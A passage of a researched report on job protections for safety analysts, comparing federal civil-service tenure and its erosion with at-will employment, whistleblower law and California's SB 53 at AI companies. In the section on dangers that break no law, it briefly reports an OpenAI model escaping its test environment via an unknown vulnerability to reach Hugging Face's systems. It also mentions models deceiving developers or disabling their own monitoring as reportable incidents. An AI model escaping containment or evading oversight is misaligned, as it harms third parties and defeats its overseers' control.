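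Most of the positions are senior. OPM's director said 97% were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. The most common words in the job titles are managerial, such as "supervisory" and "director", and Bednar found many posts in procurement, personnel and budgeting, which have more to do with running an agency than with its policies. The share of positions moved varied widely between agencies. The Office of Management and Budget moved 137 positions in a workforce of 518 people, while the Department of Agriculture moved 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000.

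The list also includes scientists. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention transferred epidemiologists, health scientists, physicians and public health advisers, whose job is to assess dangers. Bednar could not tell from the appendix what policymaking, if any, their work informs. A job title on the list does not mean that everyone with that title has lost tenure. The Department of Justice alone employs more than 10,000 attorneys, more than the number of people moved across the whole government.

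Bednar does not mention AI evaluation staff among the scientists he found. The Department of Commerce is among the five departments with the most transferred positions, and its National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested AI models for the government, but this does not show whether any particular evaluator's position was transferred.

The order has little direct effect on most federal safety analysts, since a typical engineer or toxicologist below GS-15 probably still has tenure. Her division chief, who often decides whether to pass her warning upwards, may not. Her own tenure is also less secure if the president can add her post to the list with another order. Bednar expects more transfers, and suspects that the administration began with senior managers because their classification as policymakers is the easiest to defend in court.

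Several groups have sued. Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026) describes a combined challenge by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, the American Federation of Government Employees and other unions. In a separate case, Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three weeks after the June order, contends that Congress wrote the exclusion for political appointees and never allowed presidents to apply it to career staff. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists that case, *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*, and a third suit, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*, as ongoing.

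The plaintiffs also have a constitutional argument, based on the property interest that the Supreme Court recognised in *Loudermill*. Bednar thinks that employees who already had tenure have a plausible claim that the June order took it without notice or a hearing. The Congressional Research Service is more doubtful, and suggests that employees may no longer have a property interest if the courts find that Trump had the authority to reclassify the posts.

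### Should policy staff have tenure?

Voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and he has to rely on subordinates to do it. The White House argues that officials who influence policy are especially important to this work, and that democratic self-government depends on being able to dismiss those who misbehave or perform badly. The argument has some merit. An official who drafts the options or selects the evidence can influence a decision without disobeying an order. The power to overrule her may not be enough, because the president may never find out what she left out.

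The White House also cites surveys of managers. Barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a serious underperformer. Two-thirds of senior executives say their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers. Most of these figures measure beliefs, and in practice agencies have discharged thousands of permanent employees a year. But a manager who expects to fail may never try, so even a mistaken belief can keep a poor employee in her job. This can endanger people as well as waste money, because an analyst who carelessly overlooks a cracked valve may do as much harm as a manager who ignores a good analyst's warning.

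The administration holds that reclassification does not bring back political patronage. Agencies must fill the posts on merit and without regard to political affiliation, and the June order provides a separate bonus pool for good work in them.

Critics reply that merit-based hiring does little to prevent political dismissals. Bednar, the law professor Catherine Fisk and the public policy scholar Don Moynihan have warned that the new schedule could politicise the workforce in ways not seen since the spoils system. Bednar also objects to how OPM made the February rule. OPM received more than 40,000 comments, 94% of them opposed, and he says it ignored or misrepresented many of them. People who comment on regulations are not a representative sample of the public, so the percentage is weak evidence of public opinion. His stronger point is that an agency has to answer serious objections whether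 or not they are popular.

Other critics accept the goal of presidential control but deny that it requires at-will employment. *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Scholars* (Fisk, Rosenblum and Shaw, 2026) argues that civil service protection makes presidents more effective, because it has given them a more capable administration to direct. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) points out that superiors can override their subordinates' decisions and that the president can remove the officials at the top. The president therefore stays in charge even if he cannot dismiss everyone below them.

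Much of the disagreement is about whether being able to overrule subordinates gives a president enough control. With a safety analyst, it usually does. If she writes that the valve will fail, the launch director can read her report, reject it and launch anyway, and dismissing her would give him no more authority over the decision. The administration's argument is stronger for officials who decide which reports the director sees. The June list includes many managers who may do that, but also scientists whose jobs look more like the safety analyst's.

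### A board without members or independence

An analyst who keeps her tenure still needs someone to enforce it. The MSPB has three seats and needs two members to decide cases. From January 2017 to March 2022 it had fewer than two, and for the last three of those years it had none. The board lost its quorum without any change in the law, because members' terms ended and the Senate did not confirm replacements.

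Administrative judges continued to hear appeals and issue initial decisions, but nobody could rule on requests to review those decisions, and about 3,800 cases piled up. An employee who lost could appeal directly to the Federal Circuit. If the employee won before the judge, the agency could ask the Board for review. The agency normally had to take her back or pay her in the meantime, but she might spend years without knowing whether she would keep her job.

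The Board's next lapse began early in 2025, when Trump removed Cathy Harris, one of its members, although the statute allowed him to do so only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He also removed the special counsel who led the OSC. The Board again lacked a quorum when Mary Comans, the dismissed chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), sued the government that year, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*. By March 2026 the Board had two members and was deciding cases again.

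On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision "reshapes our government".

*Slaughter* did not directly concern the MSPB, but it affected the Board almost immediately. The next day, the Supreme Court refused to hear Harris's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The refusal set no precedent, but it left in place a D.C. Circuit ruling that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove Board members.

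According to Baker and colleagues, the Board then stopped calling itself "independent" in its public descriptions, and the administration moved the Board's attorney-advisers into Schedule Policy/Career. These lawyers draft the Board's decisions, including rulings on analysts' dismissals, and now lack tenure themselves.

*Slaughter* did not repeal chapter 75 or the Whistleblower Protection Act. An agency that removes the engineer under those statutes must still prove its charges, and she can still appeal from the Board to the courts. But the Federal Circuit rarely overturns the Board's findings of fact, and many retaliation cases depend on a question of fact. If the agency says it fired her for missed deadlines and she says it fired her for her warning, the Board's view of the evidence will probably decide the case. Board members whom the president can dismiss may still decide such cases fairly,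 but they have a reason to hesitate to rule for an employee the White House wants gone.

Some employees have argued that, if the Board no longer works as Congress intended, they should be able to go straight to federal district court. In 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ordered an inquiry into whether the Board still did. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2026 because neither side had raised the argument. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also wrote that although the president's removals had changed the circumstances, courts may not rewrite the statute. Other employees can still make the argument, but at least two justices oppose it.

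### Dismissing employees before they have tenure

In early 2025 OPM directed agencies to dismiss all their probationary employees except the highest performers in "mission critical" work. Unions challenged the directive in *American Federation of Government Employees v. United States Office of Personnel Management* (2025). In its judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that OPM had acted unlawfully but did not order the agencies to reinstate the employees.

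The government has appealed, and in August 2026 it told the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals that OPM had acted within its powers and that the district court had no jurisdiction. Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* reports that the government also said the roughly 25,000 workers were "simply out of luck".

Probationers keep their protection against retaliation, but a mass dismissal makes that protection hard to use. Suppose a newly hired analyst warned about a valve in January and lost her job in February along with everyone else who joined that year. She may be able to show that her supervisor knew about the warning and that the dismissal soon followed. The agency could answer that it also dismissed thousands of people who had given no warnings. The MSPB uses such comparisons to decide whether an employer would have acted anyway. Her best evidence would be that the agency exempted similar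 colleagues but not her.

### Dismissals that cite the Constitution

The Justice Department dismissed two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, in February 2025 without giving a reason. Both were career employees with tenure. In *Quick Take*, written for a group that supports Justice Department staff, Ricketts (2026) says the evidence shows that the department had mistaken them for probationers.

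When they appealed to the MSPB, the department argued that Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president, allowed it to dismiss them for any reason or none. It did not try to prove cause. Its argument depends on their being "inferior officers", meaning officials who exercise significant legal authority under someone else's supervision. An administrative judge ruled for them in August 2025. Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026) reports that the Board's two members reversed that decision in March 2026 and accepted the department's view of Article II. They also held that the Board had no jurisdiction over such cases.

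Candela (2026), in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, warns that some civil servants could end up with fewer rights than at-will employees. Even an at-will employee can sue if her company fires her because of her race or because she complained about workplace safety. Candela argues that if Article II overrides the civil service statutes and prevents career employees from appealing to the Board, they could be fired even for an illegal reason. Candela has a personal stake, since the Justice Department dismissed her in 2025 and her appeal to the Board is pending.

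The Federal Circuit agreed in June 2026 to hear the judges' case as a full court, without first sending it to the usual panel of three. Under its rules, the court will almost never grant such a request. It scheduled the argument for 10 December 2026. The Merit Systems Protection Board Professional Association (2026), which represents professional staff at the Board, has asked the court to reverse the Board's decision.

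Employees have done better in the district courts. Comans, the FEMA official, supervised about 450 people and administered a budget of roughly $45 billion until the government fired her in February 2025. She appealed to the MSPB, where the government argued that the Board could not hear a dismissal based on Article II. She then sued instead, and the government argued that only the Board could hear her case. Judge Michael Nachmanoff held that the case belonged in court because the government had not used the civil service statutes to dismiss her.

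Nachmanoff then rejected the constitutional argument. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court had protected a naval cadet engineer whom the Navy wanted to discharge to save money. The Court held that Congress may limit the removal of inferior officers when it lets department heads appoint them. Nachmanoff concluded that *Slaughter* had not overturned *Perkins*. In *Comans v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for Comans on three of her seven counts and for the government on the other four.

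Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan, won a similar case in October 2026. She is the daughter of James Comey, the former FBI director and a longtime opponent of Trump. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, her complaint states that her office asked her to lead a major corruption case the day before it dismissed her in July 2025. The dismissal email cited Article II. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, an earlier ruling that let her sue, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) called her "by all accounts" an exemplary prosecutor.

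Furman ruled on 26 October that the dismissal was unlawful and that the government's position "flies in the face of nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent" (Whisnant, *Obama judge rebukes Trump DOJ over firing of James Comey's daughter*, 2026). He ordered her retroactive reinstatement, with back pay up to 20 December 2025, when she appeared to have accepted another job. He has not yet decided whether the department also violated her First Amendment rights. The department said it would appeal (The Dispute Index, *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful*, 2026).

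An appeals court also ruled against the government in a related case about the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Congress had given a separate advisory board the final say over hiring and firing the director, but officials tried to fire him without its approval. In *Abramowitz v. Lake* (Pillard, 2026), a unanimous panel of the District of Columbia Circuit held on 10 November that this restriction is consistent with Article II. On 4 December, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* that another dismissed immigration judge could proceed with a constitutional challenge.

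The Supreme Court will probably have to settle the issue, and the outcome may depend on which case it hears. Ricketts wants it to hear Jackler and Jaroch's case. Both are military veterans, and she thinks a 2021 Supreme Court decision about administrative patent judges effectively approved civil service protection for such officials. She fears that *Rogoff v. Trump*, which is moving quickly through the Ninth Circuit, could reach the Court first and produce a worse result for civil servants.

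If the government wins, an analyst's tenure could depend on whether she is an officer or an employee. Baker and colleagues explain that rank, staff and budget do not determine which she is. Even Comans was a close case. They conclude that she was probably an officer, because FEMA's regulations authorised her to approve certain disaster costs, but Nachmanoff doubted it. Baker and colleagues consider giving technical advice to superiors more typical of an employee.

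An engineer who only writes assessments would therefore probably be an employee. If a regulation authorised her to stop a launch, she might be an officer, and the government could claim a constitutional right to dismiss her without cause. The greatest risk is to the few analysts who have the authority to act as well as warn. Those who only advise also face some risk, because the agency first decides whether someone is an officer, and the Board has said it will not hear an officer's appeal. An engineer wrongly classified as an officer might have to spend years in court correcting the mistake.

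## What at-will employment means inside an AI company

Analysts at AI companies have never had tenure. Suppose one of them tests a new model, concludes that it could break into hospital networks, and keeps objecting after her managers decide to release it. Under the California Labor Code, they can dismiss her the same afternoon without giving a reason, as long as they notify her.

An AI company will probably give a reason for firing an analyst, even though at-will employment doesn't require one. CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, advice from the California Chamber of Commerce, warns employers that at-will status alone does not protect them against most wrongful-termination lawsuits or retaliation complaints. A careful company therefore documents missed deadlines and poor reviews, much as a federal agency would. But it does not have to prove this to an outsider unless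 the analyst first shows that a specific law protects what she did.

### Dismissals that violate public policy

Her lawyer would probably start with a legal claim created by the California courts. Gordon Tameny had worked for the oil company Arco for 15 years, managing its relations with independent petrol stations. He alleged that Arco fired him for refusing to pressure the stations into an illegal price-fixing scheme. In its personnel records, Arco gave the reasons as "incompetence" and "unsatisfactory performance". In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (Tobriner, 1980), the Supreme Court of California held that even an at-will employee can sue for being fired in violation of fundamental public policy. The court rejected Arco's argument that Tameny could sue only for breach of contract. It treated the dismissal as a tort, a civil wrong that does not depend on any promise in the contract,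 so he could also seek punitive damages.

A later case involved work closer to safety analysis. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts for a manufacturer that supplied Boeing. He alleged that the company was shipping parts that had failed his team's inspections. He complained to his managers and the company president but never to the government. The company then closed the night shift, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed him while keeping some less experienced inspectors.

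In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (Chin, 1998), the court let Green's claim go ahead. It required the public policy behind the claim to be "tethered to" a constitutional provision or a statute, and decided that federal aviation safety regulations met this test because they carried out a statute. The company had objected that Green cited the whole Federal Aviation Act instead of a specific provision, but the Court of Appeal concluded that he had adequately identified several relevant regulations.

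An AI analyst's lawyer would have fewer regulations to rely on. Chin also repeated an earlier ruling that employees cannot use this claim to enforce an employer's internal policies. If a model fails a test that the company designed for itself, and no law requires the company to act on the result, an analyst who objects to the model's release probably has no claim.

### Reports of illegal conduct

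California's general whistleblower law, *Section 1102.5* of the Labor Code (2024), forbids retaliation against an employee for reporting information that she has reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. It protects reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. When the court decided Green's case, the section protected only reports to the government.

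The section applies even if reporting violations is part of the employee's job, so an analyst avoids the problem that defeated the First Amendment claim of Richard Ceballos, the Los Angeles prosecutor. It also bars her employer from punishing her for a report it expects her to make or for one a family member has made. The family rule could matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in the AI industry, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

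The section's list does not include reports to the press. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that California's protections do not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to evaluate models and to attack them in search of weaknesses. New York's law does cover contractors.

The exception for trade secrets may be a bigger problem. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. At an AI company, trade secrets could include unreleased test results or details of how engineers trained a model, which may be the analyst's best evidence. The Supreme Court decided in the air marshal's case that a federal agency cannot remove whistleblower protection from its staff merely by adopting a secrecy regulation. A company has more freedom to decide what it treats as confidential, although a court can reject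 its claim that something is a trade secret.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But it does not expressly forbid the company to dismiss them for doing so.

### Proving why the company acted

Even if the analyst's report qualifies, the company may say it dismissed her for poor work. This happened to Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for the manufacturer PPG. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades customers had not ordered, so that a retailer would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG eventually stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him.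 Lawson had also been missing sales targets, and PPG dismissed him for failing to meet the goals of an improvement plan.

A federal trial court ruled against Lawson because he had not shown that this explanation was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (Kruger, 2022), the Supreme Court of California held that the trial court had used the wrong test. Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, an employee has to prove only that whistleblowing contributed to the firing, and the employer must prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence. Lawson could therefore win even if his poor sales had also contributed. These two standards are nearly the same as those that protect federal whistleblowers.

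Kruger wrote that a California employee must still prove an intent to retaliate, but the strategist who sued UBS under federal law did not have to prove a hostile motive. This difference may matter little in practice, since people rarely admit to retaliation and courts often infer it from timing.

Since 2024, the California Labor Code's *Section 98.6* (2024) has also created a presumption in the employee's favour if her employer punishes her within 90 days of protected activity, which includes a report under section 1102.5. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023), an analysis of the bill that introduced the rule, explains that she would need to show only that her employer knew of her activity and acted against her within that time. The employer could rebut the presumption with evidence of a legitimate reason for punishing her, such as theft.

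The bill's author argued that workers needed the presumption because they could not get the evidence to prove an employer's motive, which was largely why the state's Labor Commissioner had dismissed just over 90% of retaliation claims. The California Chamber of Commerce and other employers replied that courts already considered timing, and that 90 days was sometimes too long to suggest a connection. For an AI analyst, 90 days may be too short, because managers annoyed by a warning before a release can wait until the next reorganisation to retaliate.

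An employee who wins under section 98.6 is entitled to reinstatement and lost wages. She can also receive a penalty of up to $10,000, which LawAI considers too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat, particularly if the dismissal cost her valuable shares.

### What changes when a company sells shares to the public

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The act protects employees of companies that have publicly traded securities or must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as well as employees of some of their subsidiaries and contractors. It has therefore covered staff at Google and Meta for years. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, listed its shares in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading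 debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) filed on 26 October to sell shares, and trading began on 19 November. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic filed, and Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, expected Anthropic to go public first. So for a time, analysts doing similar work at the two companies had different rights under federal law.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who reports securities fraud, other fraud against shareholders, certain federal frauds such as wire fraud, or violations of SEC rules. She can report to a federal agency, Congress or her own supervisor. If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and she can take the case to federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint.

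The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers an analyst more money than Sarbanes-Oxley, including double back pay and a share of large penalties that the SEC collects using her information. It also covers some employees of private companies, since those companies sell securities too. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that its protection against retaliation applies only to people who have reported to the SEC. An analyst who tells only her manager about suspected securities fraud can therefore rely on Sarbanes-Oxley if her company is listed, but usually can't rely on either Act if it is private.

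A listing also gives her more to report, because a listed company must publish a prospectus and regular reports. If the company states in one of them that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, an analyst who knows that it skipped the test can report that it misled shareholders. If the company instead warns in its prospectus that its models might cause serious harm, her finding that a particular model probably will may not contradict that warning. The two Acts protect people who expose deception of investors, and a company can endanger the public without deceiving its investors.

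### Dangers that break no law

Nearly all these rules require the analyst to connect her warning to a violation of law. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case where this would be hard. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape its test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They consider it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and warned the government.

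Breaking into another company's computers can be a crime, but nobody had broken in before the escape. Section 1102.5 protects information that "discloses a violation", and a prediction that a test might go wrong does not clearly do that. The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation. So an analyst who was sure the test would break the law might have a better claim if she refused to run it than if she warned about it. By contrast, the law protects federal employees' warnings more than their refusals.

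New York protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. An analyst in a company's New York office may therefore have a claim that her colleague in San Francisco lacks. California's SB 53 has narrowed this gap, but only for covered employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

### Equity, secrecy, arbitration and visas

An analyst with a strong legal claim may still decide that objecting would put too much of her money at risk, even if the company never threatens her. AI companies pay many employees partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which usually vests in instalments. Vested equity normally belongs to the employee. Suppose the company grants her $2 million of equity that vests evenly over four years, then dismisses her after 18 months. She keeps $750,000 and loses $1.25 million, or more if the shares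 have risen in value.

A safety analyst at a private company may also need the company's permission to sell vested shares. A public listing weakens that control. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite*.

Employees also sign confidentiality agreements, and when they leave they may have to accept a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. A confidentiality agreement covers secrets such as unpublished test results, but a non-disparagement clause can forbid even opinions based entirely on public information. California law limits both by requiring many separation agreements to let workers disclose conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. An SEC rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations.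 In 2023 the SEC fined a private company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. Neither the California law nor the SEC rule clearly protects a former analyst who tells a reporter that a lawful product is dangerous.

Many American employers also require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a trial, but hearings are usually private, there is no jury, and courts rarely overturn the result. If an analyst settles or loses in arbitration, her former colleagues and the public may never learn what she warned about. Employers can generally force claims under *Tameny* or section 1102.5 into arbitration, but not Sarbanes-Oxley claims.

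Losing a job can also force a foreign employee to leave the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled employees, generally has at most 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. Winning a retaliation case usually takes much longer. California forbids employers to threaten workers with deportation for using their rights under the Labor Code, but the 60 days begin even if the employer dismisses her without mentioning her visa.

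### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would handle advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. He refused, even though he stood to lose vested equity that Sayidali and colleagues value at nearly $2 million. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

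In May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the agreements also forbade former employees to mention that the clause existed, which helps explain why few outsiders had known about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents containing the provision, some with Altman's signature. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause.

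Tenure would not have helped him, because OpenAI did not dismiss him. Most whistleblower laws would not have helped either, because they protect reports of illegal conduct to particular recipients, not general criticism. OpenAI changed course because of press coverage, which depended on people willing to risk a great deal of money.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

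- stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risks, or punishing such criticism by withholding vested equity
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- let staff discuss risks publicly, provided they protect trade secrets
- refrain from retaliating against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

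A company could accept the first request without revealing any secrets. The last is much harder to accept, because each employee would decide for herself when the other channels had failed. But it is less radical than it may seem, since federal whistleblower law already lets civil servants take many unclassified warnings of danger to the press without trying other channels first.

### What companies promise voluntarily

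In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy that describes how staff can raise concerns, including through an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation against those who do so in good faith. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. That October, it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, not to use such clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

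These promises can be broader than the law, since a company can agree to protect warnings about any danger, even if no one has broken a rule, but they are hard to enforce. An employee cannot rely on *Tameny* if her employer breaks its own policy. She could argue that the policy was part of her contract, because California courts sometimes find an implied promise in an employer's policies and conduct. But most at-will employees have signed a statement that they work at will, and the Supreme Court of California held in *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000) that this will usually defeat a claim that the employer implicitly promised to dismiss only for cause. A narrower promise not to retaliate does not contradict at-will employment and might be easier to enforce. But an employer can usually change a policy that has no fixed end date, for the future, if it gives reasonable notice.

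A company's promise is easier to enforce if it appears in a document the company is legally required to follow. LawAI explains that SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a violation of law. A listed company that describes its whistleblowing policy to investors and then ignores it might also have misled them.

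A published policy can help even if no court would enforce it. Colleagues and journalists can compare the company's conduct with what it promised, and OpenAI's reversal in 2024 suggests that embarrassment can change a company's behavior quickly. Embarrassment protects an analyst less well if her dismissal attracts no attention, or if her employer gives a plausible reason that she cannot disprove without revealing confidential information.

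### The case for at-will employment

Safety analysts often see a company's most sensitive material, including unpatched vulnerabilities and ways to defeat a model's safeguards. If managers suspect that an analyst has leaked such material, they may need to act before they can prove it. OpenAI said it dismissed safety researchers in 2026 for a "breach of trust," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), while the researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

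The federal government makes a similar allowance. An agency can remove a tenured employee who loses a security clearance that her job requires, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the MSPB may not review whether the agency was right to revoke it. But the need to act quickly justifies cutting off an analyst's access to secrets more clearly than it justifies dismissing her. A company could suspend her on full pay while someone outside her chain of command examined the evidence.

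Speed matters in ordinary management too. AI companies release new models every few months and often reorganise their teams. If a company had to give notice, allow time for improvement and then defend an appeal, it might still be arguing about an analyst's work on one model after replacing that model with another. If it could not easily correct a hiring mistake, it might also hire fewer analysts or avoid candidates with unusual views. That would be a loss, because such candidates may notice dangers that everyone else has missed. Incompetent analysts are also a safety problem, and a company that can replace them quickly may do better assessments.

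Sought-after researchers may not need much legal protection. California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, so a researcher dismissed by one laboratory can often move to another. Employers also have a reason to listen to their best people if they know those people can leave. Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, where he could write about the dangers that had worried him.

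This argument is strongest for well-known researchers with savings. A junior analyst on a visa, with most of her equity unvested, cannot leave so easily. Few companies have the most capable models for her to test. Even if she finds a better job, her former employer can still release the model she warned about, and she will no longer have access to the test results.

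## California's SB 53 and the federal AI whistleblower bill

California's general whistleblower law protects an analyst who reports illegal conduct, but not one who reports a danger that involves no illegal conduct. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects some of those reports too. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *California SB 53* (2025), sets transparency and employment rules for AI developers. The transparency rules require developers to publish information about catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The employment rules, in the Labor Code, protect staff who warn of such risks or report that their company has broken the transparency rules.

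### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Other companies have probably passed the computing threshold with newer models, but companies seldom publish how much computation they use.

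Within these companies, the new protection is for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
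- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

An analyst who tests whether a model can break into hospital networks is almost certainly a covered employee, but it is less clear who else is. LawAI points out that a security engineer might qualify because theft of the weights is on the list, though a court could also limit the term to the team that handles catastrophic risks. Until a court settles the question, engineers have to decide whether to speak up without knowing if they are covered.

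LawAI sees an advantage in the restriction because the people protected are likely to be well informed. But an engineer outside that group may be the first to notice a danger, such as a model disabling its own monitoring during training. She can still use the general whistleblower law if she reasonably believes the company has broken a rule, including one of SB 53's transparency rules.

An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them late in its passage. LawAI considers this a serious gap but suggests that a contractor who has worked full-time for a single company for a long period might persuade a court that she is legally an employee. That argument would not help someone who works for an outside evaluation organisation, since she already has an employer other than the developer.

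### Fifty people or a billion dollars

A covered employee may report a violation of the transparency rules. She may also report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The danger standard for federal civil servants is almost the same but doesn't require a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things:

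- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. Unlike the transparency rules, the employment rules cover any general-purpose model the company develops, so an analyst can warn about a small model as well as the largest.

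A serious danger can easily fall outside this definition. LawAI concludes that the risk of a criminal directing a model to attack a hospital does not qualify as a cyberattack, however many patients might die, because the model would be acting under human oversight. A fault that kills ten people on each of ten separate occasions may not qualify either, because no single incident reaches the threshold. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that New York protects warnings of significant harm to even one person. It also worries that analysts will stay silent because they cannot precisely calculate the likely harm from a new technology.

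An analyst has some room for error, because she needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists and does not have to show that a catastrophe is probable. In its findings, the legislature says it wants to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems while avoiding burdens on smaller companies. That is a reason to concentrate on extreme risks, but it justifies limiting which companies must publish reports better than it justifies limiting which warnings the law protects. Even if the law barred a company from punishing an analyst who warned about ten deaths, the company could still reject her warning.

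Employers could answer that, without a threshold, almost every argument about product safety would become a potential lawsuit. The judges in Grace Pierce's case about saccharin had the same worry. Federal law addresses this problem with a test of whether the danger is likely, imminent and serious, rather than a minimum number of victims.

The transparency rules may protect more warnings in practice than the danger standard does. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a company promises in its framework to run a test for biological weapons before every release, and managers skip it, an analyst can report the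 missing test without estimating how many people might die. The report does not have to come from a covered employee, and LawAI regards this increase in reportable safety issues as SB 53's major success. The transparency rules are less useful to an analyst whose company has kept its promises but who thinks those promises were inadequate.

### Recipients and the anonymous channel

SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, a "federal authority", a person with authority over the analyst, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists, even when a danger is imminent.

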